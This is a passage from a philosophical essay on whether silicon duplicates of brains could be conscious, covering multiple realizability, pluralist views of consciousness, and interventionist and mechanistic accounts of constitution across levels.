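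Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a part's function limits what can perform it. If a neuron only had to switch on and off, as many people imagine, a relay or a transistor might replace it. But a replacement might also have to respond to dozens of chemicals, change its own sensitivity, and adjust to its supply of energy, and each further job rules out more candidates. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that very different physical systems share some of our psychological states. Cao considers this much less likely now that neuroscientists know how much of the brain's work involves more than all-or-nothing impulses.

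Nitric oxide, which Cao discusses, is a good example. Neurons can release this gas, which passes through cell membranes, spreads in all directions, and can affect synapses on cells with no direct connection to the neuron that released it. It also widens blood vessels. If surgeons replaced a single neuron with a chip, the chip would have to detect and release the right amounts of gas, because the living cells around it would still respond. If they replaced every neuron, the chips could send one another electronic messages instead. But the surgeons would then have to calculate which cells each release of gas would have reached and when. That depends on the shape of the tissue and on nearby blood, which absorbs the gas, so copying the wiring between neurons would not be enough.

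#### Levels that don't come apart

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, the neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru argue that the brain, unlike a digital computer, has no boundary between its levels. Engineers design computers so that the levels are separate. A program uses a fixed set of instructions, such as "add these two numbers", and any processor that follows those instructions can run it, so a programmer doesn't need to know how the transistors work.

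They think this is partly because energy is scarce. A neuron that needed to fire faster could add more sodium channels, but each impulse would then use more energy. Some neurons that don't need to fire as fast adjust their potassium channels instead. The need to save energy therefore affects the cell's physical structure, which affects the signals it can send. An engineer can't treat the metabolism as a power supply and copy only the signals. Godfrey-Smith argues similarly in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that experience is based in cognitive processes that are part of a living metabolism.

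Some neurons release transmitter in amounts that vary smoothly with their voltage, instead of firing impulses. Research from the 1990s found that these graded signals can carry more information per second than impulses. When many firing neurons connect to one of these cells, it blends their separate impulses into a continuous signal. In other neurons, the branches that receive signals, called dendrites, produce small impulses of their own. These can travel towards or away from the cell body, and they help the dendrite detect the order in which signals arrived. A standard artificial neuron loses this order because it only adds up its inputs.

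Neurons also influence one another through electric fields. When many cells are active together, they create a field that slightly changes the voltage of nearby cells, even without a synapse between them. Suppose a cell fires when its voltage reaches −50 millivolts, and its synapses have brought it to −50.2. A field that raises the voltage by 0.1 millivolts won't make the cell fire, but a smaller input will now be enough to do so. If the field raises the voltage by 0.3 millivolts, the cell fires at once. The effect depends on how well the tissue conducts electricity and on the geometry of the brain, neither of which would appear in a list of the connections between neurons.

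From such cases, Milinkovic and Aru derive three conditions that a conscious artificial system might have to meet. It would have to combine continuous and discrete signals, its activity at different scales would have to be interdependent, and its structure and its activity would have to shape each other. They say that these conditions are at best necessary and probably incomplete. They don't rule out artificial consciousness, but suggest that it might require different hardware, perhaps using fluids or electric fields. They accept that digital computers can approximate continuous processes but insist that brains actually have them. This raises the question of whether an approximation would be enough for experience, which Block also raised about freezing.

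#### Similarity in degrees

Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with changing his mind, objects more generally to the way philosophers talk about a perfect functional duplicate, as though any two systems either had the same functions or didn't. We can describe what a brain does in more or less detail, and at a fine enough grain any physical change makes some difference to it. For example, a chip might respond a millisecond later than the neuron it replaced, or two processes that used to happen at the same moment might happen at slightly different times. Godfrey-Smith thinks there is no answer to how accurate the timing of a "perfect" duplicate has to be, and that we can only say how similar the two systems are.

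He thinks this undermines the argument from fading qualia. As surgeons replaced one neuron after another, small differences would build up in the person's brain and behaviour. She might speak with a slightly different rhythm or repeat a movement less exactly. Since her functions would change along the way, he sees no reason to believe her experience would stay the same.

If Godfrey-Smith is right, nobody can follow the difference-maker procedure exactly in the silicon case, because the surgeons can't change the neural level while holding every finer detail of the computational level fixed. But this doesn't show that experience consists in anything biological. A copy of an antique clock might never tick quite like the original, but it could still tell the time. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes the same point about bodily regulation, arguing that a simulated process may differ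 physically from the biological one and still perform a similar function. If the swap is impossible, one argument against the biological view fails, but defenders of that view still need evidence for it.

Godfrey-Smith thinks experience depends on both the signals that pass from cell to cell in a nervous system and the slower, more diffuse rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. Such rhythms seem to be involved in attention even in flies. In one study, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and their brain activity mostly followed the large object's flicker. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains while the flies saw the smaller object. Afterwards the flies were more likely to attend to the smaller object, and their own faster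 brain rhythm, at about 20 to 30 cycles per second, synchronized with its flicker.

Godfrey-Smith connects the brain's rhythms with how experience seems to us. At any moment, a person may be looking at a face while vaguely aware of her posture, a noise in the street and her own tiredness, and all of this affects how things feel overall. If the brain's state is a large pattern that every sense can disturb, we would expect experience to have this character. Block asked why the constant flicker of electric lights, which might affect the rhythms, has no obvious effect on our experience. Godfrey-Smith called it a good question and left it open. The fly experiments show only that the rhythms accompany attention, so they support his view only if attention in flies is evidence about experience.

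In his talk, he said that an artificial system with similar large-scale rhythms might be conscious, and that it might not have to be alive. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he is more pessimistic about building such a system, arguing that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce the rhythms.

### Whether a coarser duplicate is enough

Functionalists can accept nearly all of this biology but deny that a duplicate has to copy it. When Godfrey-Smith presented his argument, Chalmers pointed to his own remark in *The Conscious Mind* that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Neurons are noisy, so even the original brain doesn't respond identically each time. If a neuron responds to a certain signal after anywhere from 9 to 11 milliseconds, a chip that responds after 10.4 milliseconds behaves as the neuron itself could have.

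Godfrey-Smith replied that comparing single responses is a mistake because neurons change as a result of their own activity. How a cell responds depends partly on its earlier activity, so small differences compound. He also regards noise as another difference between how living and artificial systems function.

But engineers could make chips that change with use, and a person's own brain might have developed differently if the noise had been different. If she could live through the same year twice, she would probably have slightly different thoughts the second time without being any less conscious. So a duplicate that gradually drifted from what she would have done wouldn't have failed for that reason alone. It needs only to keep doing things she *might* have done, and the facts about compounding don't show that it would stop.

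The argument from fading qualia doesn't need a perfect duplicate either. Suppose that Joe, halfway through the operation, responds a few milliseconds more slowly than before and calls the players' uniforms bright red. If he actually sees a tepid pink, he is still badly wrong about his own experience, and the delay doesn't explain why. Godfrey-Smith can avoid this by saying that Joe's judgements would change along with his experience, but then the chips would have failed in a way we could observe. He could instead join Block in allowing that Joe might be wrong. Either way, the tiny differences do little to answer Chalmers unless they add up to a large change in how Joe thinks.

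The reply needs evidence that the details can vary without affecting the mind. Weiskopf (2020) finds some by comparing the early stages of vision across species, where different physical mechanisms can converge on the same functional properties at more than one level. He argues that scientists need no special descriptions to see the similarity, whereas critics of multiple realizability often suspect that such properties look the same only because they are described loosely. SelfAwarePatterns gives a simpler example. A muscle depends on intricate molecular machinery, yet for centuries people have used much cruder machines to do the work of animals.

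Both examples concern abilities that we can observe directly. An engineer who wants to replace a horse with an engine can measure how much the engine pulls and leave out whatever doesn't affect that. If she wants to preserve experience, she needs some other way to decide what to leave out. She could drop every detail that made no noticeable difference to what people say and do, but this is safe only if their behaviour shows whether they are still having experiences. If she kept every detail as a precaution, she would face all the difficulties that Cao and Godfrey-Smith describe.

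The electric fields show how hard the choice is. Suppose engineers discovered that the fields affect what people report. Their duplicate would then have to reproduce those effects, but it could do so without any field, by calculating how much each cell's voltage would have shifted and adjusting each chip to match. A computational functionalist would say that nothing important was missing. Block would still ask whether the field itself mattered, and the duplicate's reports would be the same either way.

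## The position that no single level is the right one

Some philosophers doubt that there is a right level. Agnostics, functionalists and defenders of biology mostly assume that there is one, even if nobody can find out which it is. The doubters agree that the duplicate's reports can't settle whether she is in pain, but they think the question is flawed as well as the test.

### Two kinds that fit the same evidence

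Chin calls the difficulty the "multiple-kinds problem". Suppose Prinz's neurofunctional theory is correct about people. Everyone whose brain works as the theory describes belongs to a narrow kind, defined by both the neurons and their role. If we leave some of the biological details out of the definition, we get a broader kind that contains the same people and their silicon duplicates.

Everyone scientists have questioned about their experiences belongs to both kinds, so both fit the human evidence equally well. They differ only in whether they include the duplicate. Chin asks which kind contains all conscious beings and nothing else.

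In his earlier thesis, Chin found the same pattern in a real dispute about when a human foetus could first feel pain. Indirect connections between the thalamus and the cortex are present from about 16 weeks, direct connections from about 23, and a particular kind of electrical activity in these connections from about 28. Each addition comes with more of the behaviour we associate with pain. Adults have all three, so studying adults doesn't show which of them pain requires.

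### Whether the best explanation can choose

Chin argues that Prinz's own standard for accepting an identity, how much it explains, can't choose between the two kinds:

1. In people, both structures accompany experience, and both are systematically related to what people say and do.
2. A theorist who identifies experience with the narrow structure can explain these facts, but she classifies the duplicate as unconscious without any evidence about its experience.
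3. A theorist who identifies experience with the broad structure can explain the same facts, but she classifies the duplicate as conscious, also without evidence.
4. Neither theory is simpler, since each still needs both structures.
5. The best explanation therefore doesn't favour either identity.

A functionalist could answer that her theory is simpler in another way, because it puts fewer conditions on experience. If the shared organisation already explains what people and duplicates say, she could argue, there is no reason to require neurons as well. But her theory also implies that there are more conscious beings, and someone who wants to assume as little as possible could count those extra beings against its simplicity.

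The functionalist's theory also covers more cases, including the duplicate. This makes it bolder but doesn't give it more evidence, because nobody has observed whether a duplicate has experiences. Covering more cases is often a virtue. Newton's law of gravity, for example, gained support because it applied to the moon as well as to falling apples, and astronomers could observe the moon's motion.

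Other identities in science don't all support the same side either. A functionalist can compare experience to temperature, which doesn't depend on what a gas is made of, while a defender of biology can compare it to water, which has to be H2O.

Scientists had evidence about which details mattered for temperature and water. Two gases at the same temperature pass no net heat to each other, whatever they are made of, and a substance that only looked like water would react differently with other chemicals. To settle the question for experience in the same way, we would need an effect that everyone attributed to experience itself, and not just to the organisation that people share with their duplicates, but nobody has identified one.

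Chin's argument therefore survives all three objections, but it doesn't rule out using explanation to choose a level. He says in his thesis that the current standards fail and that he still expects the inference to help if someone can specify better ones. Rules for deciding which of two causes really produced an effect are one candidate.

### Papineau's vague concepts

In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau argues that no single level is the right one, so better standards could not help us find it. The paper largely condenses a chapter of his 2002 book *Thinking about Consciousness*.

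He accepts that experiments can eliminate many candidates for what pain is. Brain activity that occurs only in stabbing pains can't be pain, because people report other pains without it. Activity that occurs in both pain and sensations of heat can't be pain either, because people report heat without pain. But at least two candidates will remain after every such test: a physical property of human brains and a structural property that the silicon duplicate shares.

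In Papineau's view, our concept of pain is too vague for there to be a fact about whether the duplicate is in pain, so "not even God" could know. He thinks we form the concept by having or imagining an experience and thinking "that experience". The concept then refers to whatever it serves to track in people. Since the physical and structural properties always occur together in people, nothing about the concept makes it refer to one and not the other.

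He borrows an analogy from Block. Suppose an Arctic people had a word for whale oil, and traders then brought them a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. Their word covered the new product if it meant anything that looked and worked like whale oil, but not if it meant only oil from whales. Nobody had needed to decide which it meant. Once the speakers knew how the two oils differed, they had nothing more to discover and could only choose how to use the word.

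Pain seems different, because it seems that the duplicate must either be conscious or not. Papineau replies that the duplicate definitely feels however it feels, but it is vague whether its state is similar enough to ours to count as "pain", or even as "conscious". He thinks we expect a further fact because we picture pain as something over and above the physical and structural properties, which a materialist isn't entitled to do. In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, Brown and Papineau apply a similar idea to illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist. They point out that illusionists and their physicalist opponents agree about what the world is made of.

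A materialist can accept that pain is nothing beyond the two properties and still hold that it is definitely one of them. Chin objects that a concept can refer to one property even when another always accompanies it. If people of above-average height always had thighbones of above-average length, "tall" would still refer to height. Papineau therefore has to show that nothing else about our concept of pain determines which of the two properties it refers to. Chin thinks Papineau shows only that this might be so. If "pain" works like "water", scientists could discover what it refers to even though the people who use the word don't know.

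Papineau's view is hard to accept if we imagine the duplicate stepping on a nail and screaming. We ordinarily think that the duplicate is either in pain or not, and that this affects whether we ought to help. Papineau expects that in practice we would soon treat the duplicate as conscious, and he thinks it is dangerous to make moral decisions wait for an answer about consciousness. But we usually care about someone because she is in pain, so if there is no fact about whether the duplicate is in pain, we need some other reason to care.

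The problem could also arise between people. Papineau imagines a case in which the mechanisms of pain in men and women carry out the same computations with different arrangements of neurons. Women then couldn't take men's reports of pain at face value, he says. Most people are more confident that both sexes feel pain than they are in any theory of how concepts refer, so they could reasonably take this as a reason to doubt his argument.

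### Irvine's case for dropping the concept

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine went further in 2013 and recommended that scientists stop using the concept of consciousness. According to Chin, Irvine argues that the concept doesn't pick out a scientific kind, meaning a group of things with enough in common to support general conclusions, but she doesn't deny that people have experiences.

Researchers measure consciousness in different ways, and Irvine found that each measure leads them to a different set of mechanisms. The measures can conflict. In blindsight, a patient's reports suggest that he isn't conscious of a line, but his accurate guesses suggest that he is. Irvine argues that collecting more data has made the problem worse, because new measures keep producing new candidates for consciousness. Scientists already have names for these candidates, which include particular forms of attention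 and perception, and she thinks calling them "consciousness" as well only causes confusion.

If she is right, the difference-maker method has no single outcome to measure. Changing a brain process could alter one sign of consciousness but not another. An experimenter could report both results but couldn't say whether the process made a difference to consciousness.

Chin finds this too pessimistic. Behaviourism kept most scientists away from consciousness for much of the twentieth century, and a common research programme has existed only since the 1990s. With more research, the mechanisms may turn out to have more in common than they seem to now. He also notes that Irvine gives no example of scientists abandoning a concept because it covered several kinds. Biologists still use the concept of species, even though it covers several kinds.

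Irvine's proposal would change little in many laboratories, where researchers could say "attention" or "report" when that was what they had measured. The effect would be greater in a hospital. A doctor could find out which signals reach an anaesthetised patient's cortex and whether she later remembers the operation, but whether she had been conscious of it would no longer be a scientific question. Irvine's view allows for a fact about what the patient felt, but it leaves scientists without a concept for investigating it.

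### Lee's deflationary pluralism

Someone could also accept that there is a fact about who is conscious but think that it matters less than we suppose. Lee (2012) develops such a view, which he calls deflationary pluralism, in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*. He argues that this view is plausible if experience is a complex physical or functional property.

Lee calls a property consciousness-like if its role resembles the role of consciousness in people. A human brain has many such properties, some more abstract and some more detailed. On one version of his view, several of them are about equally important, and no level stands out as the level of consciousness.

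Lee imagines a superintelligent alien scientist who has no experiences but knows exactly how human brains work. If experience is a complex physical property, introspection doesn't show us what that property is, so the alien would understand its nature better than we do. Lee doubts that the alien would find one level far more significant than the rest after describing the brain at many levels. He thinks this should make us less sure that consciousness marks a deep division in nature.

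Another version of the view concerns beings unlike us. Suppose consciousness in people is a way of combining information through neurons that fire together 40 times a second. Aliens without neurons might combine information by some other process. Lee says they would not be conscious but might have a property just as significant as consciousness.

One could reply that these aliens are conscious too, because consciousness is whatever we have in common with them. Lee answers that the common property might have to be extremely abstract. A human baby and Commander Data, for example, might share only an organisation that a bumblebee or a smartphone also has.

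If Lee is right, whether the duplicate is conscious could be what he calls an empty question. Such a question can have a definite answer, but the answer doesn't tell us where an important boundary lies. On Papineau's view, by contrast, the question has no answer. Derek Parfit had argued that whether a person would survive being teleported can be an empty question. He refused to say the same about pain, because he could not believe that the difference between great pain and no experience could be merely verbal.

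Deflationary pluralism accepts that there is a fact about whether the duplicate is in pain, but denies that this fact has special importance. The duplicate could be in a state that matters just as much as pain even if it is definitely not in pain, so proving that it wasn't conscious wouldn't excuse mistreating it. Lee says little about moral importance in this paper, and his alien scientist is a questionable judge of it. A person with a burnt hand can know that pain is bad without knowing its physical nature, and a scientist who has never felt anything might overlook that badness. Dualists can reject the argument at an earlier step, because they think the alien doesn't know everything about experience.

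### A finer classification of experiences

Chin proposes that researchers stop looking for one kind and name several. He takes the idea from biology, which has at least nine serious competing definitions of a species. One groups animals that can breed with each other, another those with a common line of descent, and another those that occupy the same ecological niche. Populations with different lines of descent can sometimes interbreed, so one species on the first definition may contain several on the second. Biologists choose the definition that suits their work. Someone reconstructing the history of life will usually group organisms by descent, while someone asking why organisms fall into distinct groups may prefer to group them by interbreeding.

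Godfrey-Smith makes a similar distinction for animals. He separates basic feelings, such as pain and thirst, from experiences that combine the senses with memory and attention, and he reserves the word "consciousness" for the latter. He can therefore ask whether squid feel pain without asking whether they are conscious.

Chin would likewise distinguish neurofunctional states, which only beings with the right biology have, from functional states, which people share with their duplicates. Some theories that look like rivals might then be about different things. Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider study how a system makes information widely available and monitors its own processing. Harry Haladjian and Carlos Montemayor study the biological processes behind emotion and empathy. In his thesis, Chin argues that each group of scientists may stipulate which kind it means by "phenomenal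 consciousness" once research has identified the kinds.

Chalmers had already rejected this approach. Either a mouse has experiences or it doesn't, he wrote, and we can't "define the mouse's experience into or out of existence". The comparison with species also fails. Once biologists know which animals interbreed and which share ancestors, they don't seem to be missing a fact about which group is the real species. Using Chin's classification, a researcher could say that the screaming duplicate was in functional but not neurofunctional pain, but a doctor deciding whether to give it an anaesthetic would still ask whether functional pain hurts.

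Papineau would say that the doctor's question has no answer. Chin doesn't say this, but he accepts that researchers would still have to show that the new kinds explain something, work out what each kind means for the being that has it, and decide which kinds matter morally. Until they do, the classification can keep scientists from misunderstanding each other, but no one can use it to decide how to treat the duplicate.

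### Demands on the substrate as constraints

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, keep the question of which level matters but deny that a being's material is a level of its own. They rank five ways of describing what a system does, from the coarsest to the finest:

- *Behavioural:* how it responds to inputs.
- *Computational:* which algorithms it carries out.
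- *Causal-structural:* how its physical parts affect one another.
- *Organismic:* how it regulates and maintains itself.
- *Organism-environment:* how its actions and senses connect it with its surroundings.

Each description supervenes on the next finer one, so two systems with the same causal structure, for example, can't carry out different algorithms.

A requirement for a certain material limits what can fill a role at one or more of these levels. According to one theory, the parts of a conscious system must affect one another through electromagnetic fields. This constrains the causal-structural level. A requirement for carbon chemistry constrains the organismic level, because it limits what a self-maintaining system can be made of. Block requires certain mechanisms but doesn't say which role they must fill, so Chandaria and colleagues place his requirement at three levels. "The biological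 view" therefore covers several rivals to functionalism. Its defenders may disagree with one another about the level, and some may agree with a functionalist about the role and disagree only about what can fill it.

Constraints can also be indirect or direct. Under an indirect constraint, only a certain mechanism can fill the role, but the role is what makes up consciousness. Under a direct constraint, the mechanism itself is part of consciousness. So if Prinz's surgeons preserved the role without neurons, they would refute the claim that only neurons can fill it, but not the claim that neurons are part of experience.

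The framework simplifies some views. Choosing a level doesn't settle how finely to describe it. For example, theorists who agree that experience requires a workspace may disagree about whether its capacity must be limited. A simple ranking also doesn't fit theories like Milinkovic and Aru's well, because they think relations between scales matter. And if physics describes only what particles do and not what they are, requiring a certain material may be a way of requiring certain functions at a very fine grain.

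Chandaria and colleagues don't choose a level. They combine the levels in a weighted average:

P(conscious) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅,

where each w is the probability that a level is the critical one, and each p is the probability that the system has the right organisation at that level. For current language models, the result ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the weights and on how they read the evidence. They warn that these figures illustrate the effect of different assumptions and don't establish a range for the true probability.

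We can do the same calculation for Prinz's duplicate. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness and to the view that electrochemical mechanisms must carry them out. The duplicate meets the first condition and fails the second, so the probability that it is conscious is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The operation shows which conditions the duplicate meets but gives no reason to change the weights. Chandaria and colleagues also set aside the possibility that there is no fact about whether a system is conscious. If Papineau is right that there is no such fact about the duplicate, 0.5 doesn't estimate anything.

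## Can one level be changed while the others stay fixed?

Agnostics, functionalists and defenders of biology all argue about an experiment that changes one level and holds the others constant. But a level that supervenes on another can't change unless the other does, which limits what the experiment could hold constant, even with perfect technique. We can state this limit exactly using the philosopher James Woodward's theory of interventions.

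### What counts as an intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward proposed, roughly, that X causes Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X. The intervention must change X in a way that rules out other explanations of the change in Y.

Suppose doctors want to know whether a drug relieves pain. If the patients could choose, those in the worst pain might take the drug more often, and it would look useless. The doctors therefore toss a coin for each patient. The toss, I, is an intervention on taking the drug, X, with respect to pain, Y, if it meets four conditions, which Kistler (2025) quotes in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*:

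1. I causes X. The toss determines whether the patient gets the drug.
2. I overrides the other causes of X. The patient's own wishes no longer make a difference.
3. I affects Y only through X. The toss must not relieve pain in some other way, such as by making the winners hopeful.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that works by a route outside X. Heads must not come up more often for patients with milder injuries.

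Philosophers call an intervention that meets these conditions "surgical". To find out whether X directly causes Y, the experimenter must also hold fixed every other variable she is considering.

### The asymmetry between levels

If a higher level H supervenes on a lower level L, the state of L determines the state of H, so H = f(L).

In a gas with only two molecules, L could be their individual energies and H their average energy. An experimenter could change L from (2, 4) to (1, 5) while H stayed at 3. But she couldn't raise H to 4 without changing the energy of at least one molecule.

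The same holds for any two levels where a function f determines the state of H from the state of L. An intervention can change L without changing H if the current state of H has several realizers, meaning that f gives that state for more than one state of L. No intervention can change H while all of L stays fixed, because f gives only one value for each state of L. If the current state of H had only one realizer, neither level could change without the other.

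In Prinz's silicon case, surgeons change a person's neurons but keep her computations the same, which is possible in principle. It is impossible in principle to do the reverse and change her computations while every fact about her neurons stays the same.

When the engineer reconnected the adding machine's relays so that it no longer carried digits, she changed both levels, even though she kept the same relays, because a full description of the hardware includes the connections. Surgeons who kept all of a person's neurons but rewired them would likewise change both levels.

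With more than two levels, holding all the others constant is too strict a requirement. Replacing neurons also replaces their molecules, so the surgeons can hold constant only the levels *above* the neural one. A positive result would not show whether the important properties were neural or molecular.

The asymmetry also affects what each side can show. If experience changed when L changed and H stayed fixed, H would not be enough for experience. No experiment could show in the same way that L isn't enough, at least if experience supervenes on L, because holding all of L fixed would hold experience fixed too. Functionalists therefore have to rely on null results, in which L varies and experience stays the same. Agnostics say we can't interpret such results when the evidence is behaviour. The functionalist's task is harder because of how the levels are related, and this difficulty is not evidence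 that biology matters.

Woodward's original conditions also imply that a mental property doesn't cause actions if it supervenes on the brain without being identical with a physical property, as Baumgartner (2013) explains in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*. Suppose that a decision supervenes on a brain process without being identical with it, and that the brain process causes an action. To show that the decision causes the action too, someone would have to change the decision independently of the brain process. Supervenience makes this impossible, so the conditions imply that the decision doesn't cause the action. Baumgartner thinks something is wrong with a theory of causation that excludes mental causes by definition.

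### Craver's mutual manipulability

Even when an experimenter can change L alone, a positive result doesn't show that she has altered a constituent. She may have done something more like unplugging the adding machine. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed separating constituents from causes by experimenting in both directions. On his account, called mutual manipulability, a part's activity is a constituent of the whole's activity if changing either one changes the other.

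Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, illustrates this with spatial memory in rats. In a top-down experiment, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) recorded activity in the hippocampus while rats navigated. Morris and colleagues (1982) worked from the bottom up, damaging the hippocampus and finding that the rats navigated worse. Together, the results suggest that the hippocampus is part of the mechanism of spatial memory.

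A microwave oven's radiation fails this test for the heat of soup, because pouring boiling water into the soup heats it without changing the radiation.

Craver also used mutual manipulability to exclude mere correlates. Scanners detect more blood flowing to certain areas of the brain when someone performs a mental task. But preventing the increase would not stop the person from performing the task, so Craver concluded that the blood flow isn't part of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that such examples show Craver needs mutual manipulability to be necessary for constitution as well as sufficient. Craver says he meant it only as a sufficient condition.

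### The "fat-handed" objection

Craver originally required both changes to be interventions in Woodward's sense. The asymmetry between levels seems to rule out one of them. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue as follows:

1. What the whole does supervenes on what its parts do.
2. Anything that changes the whole's activity therefore also changes the activity of at least one part.
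3. Wholes and their parts don't cause each other's activities, so the change can't reach the part by way of the whole.
4. It must reach the part by a separate path, which violates Woodward's third condition.
5. Nobody can therefore change a part by intervening on the whole.

A manipulation that changes more than one variable at once is called "fat-handed", as if someone had reached for one piano key and pressed two. Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. Its cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse, and together these events constitute the folding. A touch causes both the folding and the release of potassium, so it is fat-handed, even though it may look like an intervention on the plant as a whole. If mutual manipulability were the test of constitution, the release would not count as part of the folding, and nothing would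 count as a constituent of anything.

The objection applies to consciousness. If an experience consists in brain activity, a picture or a pinprick that changes the experience must also change that activity. A researcher therefore can't change the experience first and then check whether the brain activity changes.

Romero (2015), in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms*, describes the conflict as an inconsistent triad of Woodward's theory, Craver's account and the view that there is no causation between a whole and its parts. He thinks the tension is only apparent, and that we can understand experiments across levels as fat-handed interventions.

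A few philosophers would give up the third claim. In *The Philosopher's Error*, Amin discusses Woodward's example of a nerve cell, where the voltage across the whole membrane affects the ion channels, which are parts of the membrane, after a very short delay. Woodward accepts that the variables describing the membrane and the channels are causally related, but denies that a whole causally affects its parts. Amin finds this combination odd. Most philosophers of mechanisms nevertheless side with David Lewis, who pointed out that saying a whole sentence doesn't cause someone to say its first half. The delay in Woodward's example also suggests that an earlier state of the membrane affects a later state of the channels, which isn't the relation between an activity and its own constituents.

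### Woodward's relaxed conditions

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argued that the usual arguments against higher-level causes are mistaken about what an experimenter should hold fixed. He responded to the problem of supervenience by relaxing his conditions so that an intervention on X may also change whatever X supervenes on. If someone changes a person's decision, and the person's brain changes with it, the decision can still count as a cause of what the person does next.

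Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that we shouldn't treat a realizer as a possible confounder. In the drug trial, the severity of a patient's injury could confound the result because it can vary separately from the drug. A decision can't change without a change in its realizer, so the two aren't rival explanations in the same way.

The relaxed conditions allow interventions on a whole with respect to its parts, but they create a new problem for Craver. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that if whole and part are mutually manipulable, Woodward's definition implies that each causes the other. This contradicts the assumption that constitution isn't causation. Kistler also reports an objection by Blanchard, who thinks the relaxed conditions credit wholes with causal abilities that belong only to their parts. For instance, a suitcase with a magnet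 inside might count as causing a compass needle to move, even though only the magnet moves it.

The relaxed conditions allow Prinz's method to include experiments on the computational level, but any such experiment also changes the neural level. If the person's reports change, the result doesn't show which level was responsible. To decide that, we would need another standard, such as proportionality, which concerns how closely a cause matches its effect.

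### No De-Coupling

In 2017, Baumgartner and Casini turned the objection into a definition. If nobody can change a whole without changing its constituents, they thought, then that impossibility could be what distinguishes constitution. According to their No De-Coupling account, an activity is a constituent of a phenomenon if it belongs to a set that meets four conditions:

- *Parthood:* the activities in the set take place within the phenomenon's region of space and time.
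- *Coupling:* every cause of the phenomenon that researchers are considering also causes a change in at least one member of the set.
- *Minimality:* removing any member would break the coupling.
- *No de-coupling:* the coupling survives however many further causes the researchers consider.

Suppose the phenomenon is pain and the set contains the activities of certain neurons. Burns, cuts and headaches all change a person's pain, and each also changes the activity of at least one of these neurons. If researchers found that hypnosis changed the pain but none of these activities, the set would fail the test. If they searched for years without finding any such cause, they could infer that the activities constitute the pain. A model that contained only causes could reproduce the same data, but Baumgartner and Casini say it couldn't explain why nothing changes the pain without also changing at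 least one of the activities. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, say that on this view researchers postulate constitution because it best explains their failure to find such a cause.

The main weakness is that the search never ends, because the next cause could always break the coupling. Researchers can therefore establish constitution only by induction, as Baumgartner and Casini accept. Researchers also can't conclusively rule out an activity, because it might belong to another set that passes.

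The account is harder to apply to experience than to a folding leaf. Chalmers thinks that a law of nature ties experience to the brain's organisation. Such a law would also make the coupling unbreakable, so constitution isn't the only possible explanation. The parthood condition might exclude Chalmers's view, but only if we already know that the brain activity is part of the experience and doesn't just accompany it. We can see that a mimosa's cells are inside its leaves, but we can't see where an experience is in the same way.

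In 2020, Baumgartner, Casini and Beate Krickel proposed a successor that replaces the endless search with an intervention that must change the part and the whole at the same time and directly cause no more than one change at each lower level. Kistler objects that biological mechanisms rarely allow this. When something touches a roundworm's head, several sensory neurons respond in parallel, and each contains many ion channels that change shape at the same time. Activities later in the process also don't qualify, because the intervention causes them only indirectly.

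### Causal betweenness

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, agree that nobody can intervene on a whole without also directly changing its parts. But they argue that scientists don't need to, because a top-down experiment actually changes the input that starts a process.

In their example, a tap on a roundworm's head is the input, and the worm's backward movement is the output. A constituent of the process is whatever lies causally between the two. To show that a certain touch neuron does, scientists can carry out three experiments:

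- They tap the head while preventing the neuron from firing, and find that the worm doesn't back up, or does so differently.
- They stimulate the neuron directly, and the worm backs up.
- They tap the head and record the neuron firing as the worm backs up.

The neuron's activity must also match across the experiments in both kind and amount. For example, brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron. But brushing never makes the neuron fire at such an extreme level, so these two findings don't show that brushing kills the neuron.

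None of the experiments requires changing the whole while keeping its parts fixed. Craver and colleagues say that passing them is enough to show that a part is a constituent, but that some constituents don't pass. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other takes over, so the experiment may show no effect even though both kidneys normally help regulate the blood. The part of a bicycle frame that holds the pedal axle is necessary for riding, but stimulating it doesn't make the bicycle move.

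Baumgartner and Casini's main criticism is that this account turns constitution into a kind of causation. The neuron is an effect of the tap and a cause of the backward movement, so finding constituents is just finding the steps in between. They also construct a case that passes all the experiments even though the tap never has its effect through the supposed constituent. We can adapt it to a worm that behaves differently at different temperatures:

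| Temperature | What the touch neuron does | What makes the worm back up |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Fires whether or not there is a tap | The touch neuron and a second neuron that responds to the tap |
| Mild | Doesn't respond to the tap | The touch neuron alone, if someone stimulates it |
| Warm | Fires in response to the tap | The second neuron alone |

Silencing the touch neuron stops the cold worm from backing up, stimulating it makes the mild worm back up, and recording from it in the warm worm shows that it fires after a tap. But there is no temperature at which the tap makes the worm back up by making the touch neuron fire. The published conditions are therefore incomplete, but the approach isn't hopeless, because scientists could avoid the mistake by doing all the experiments at one temperature.

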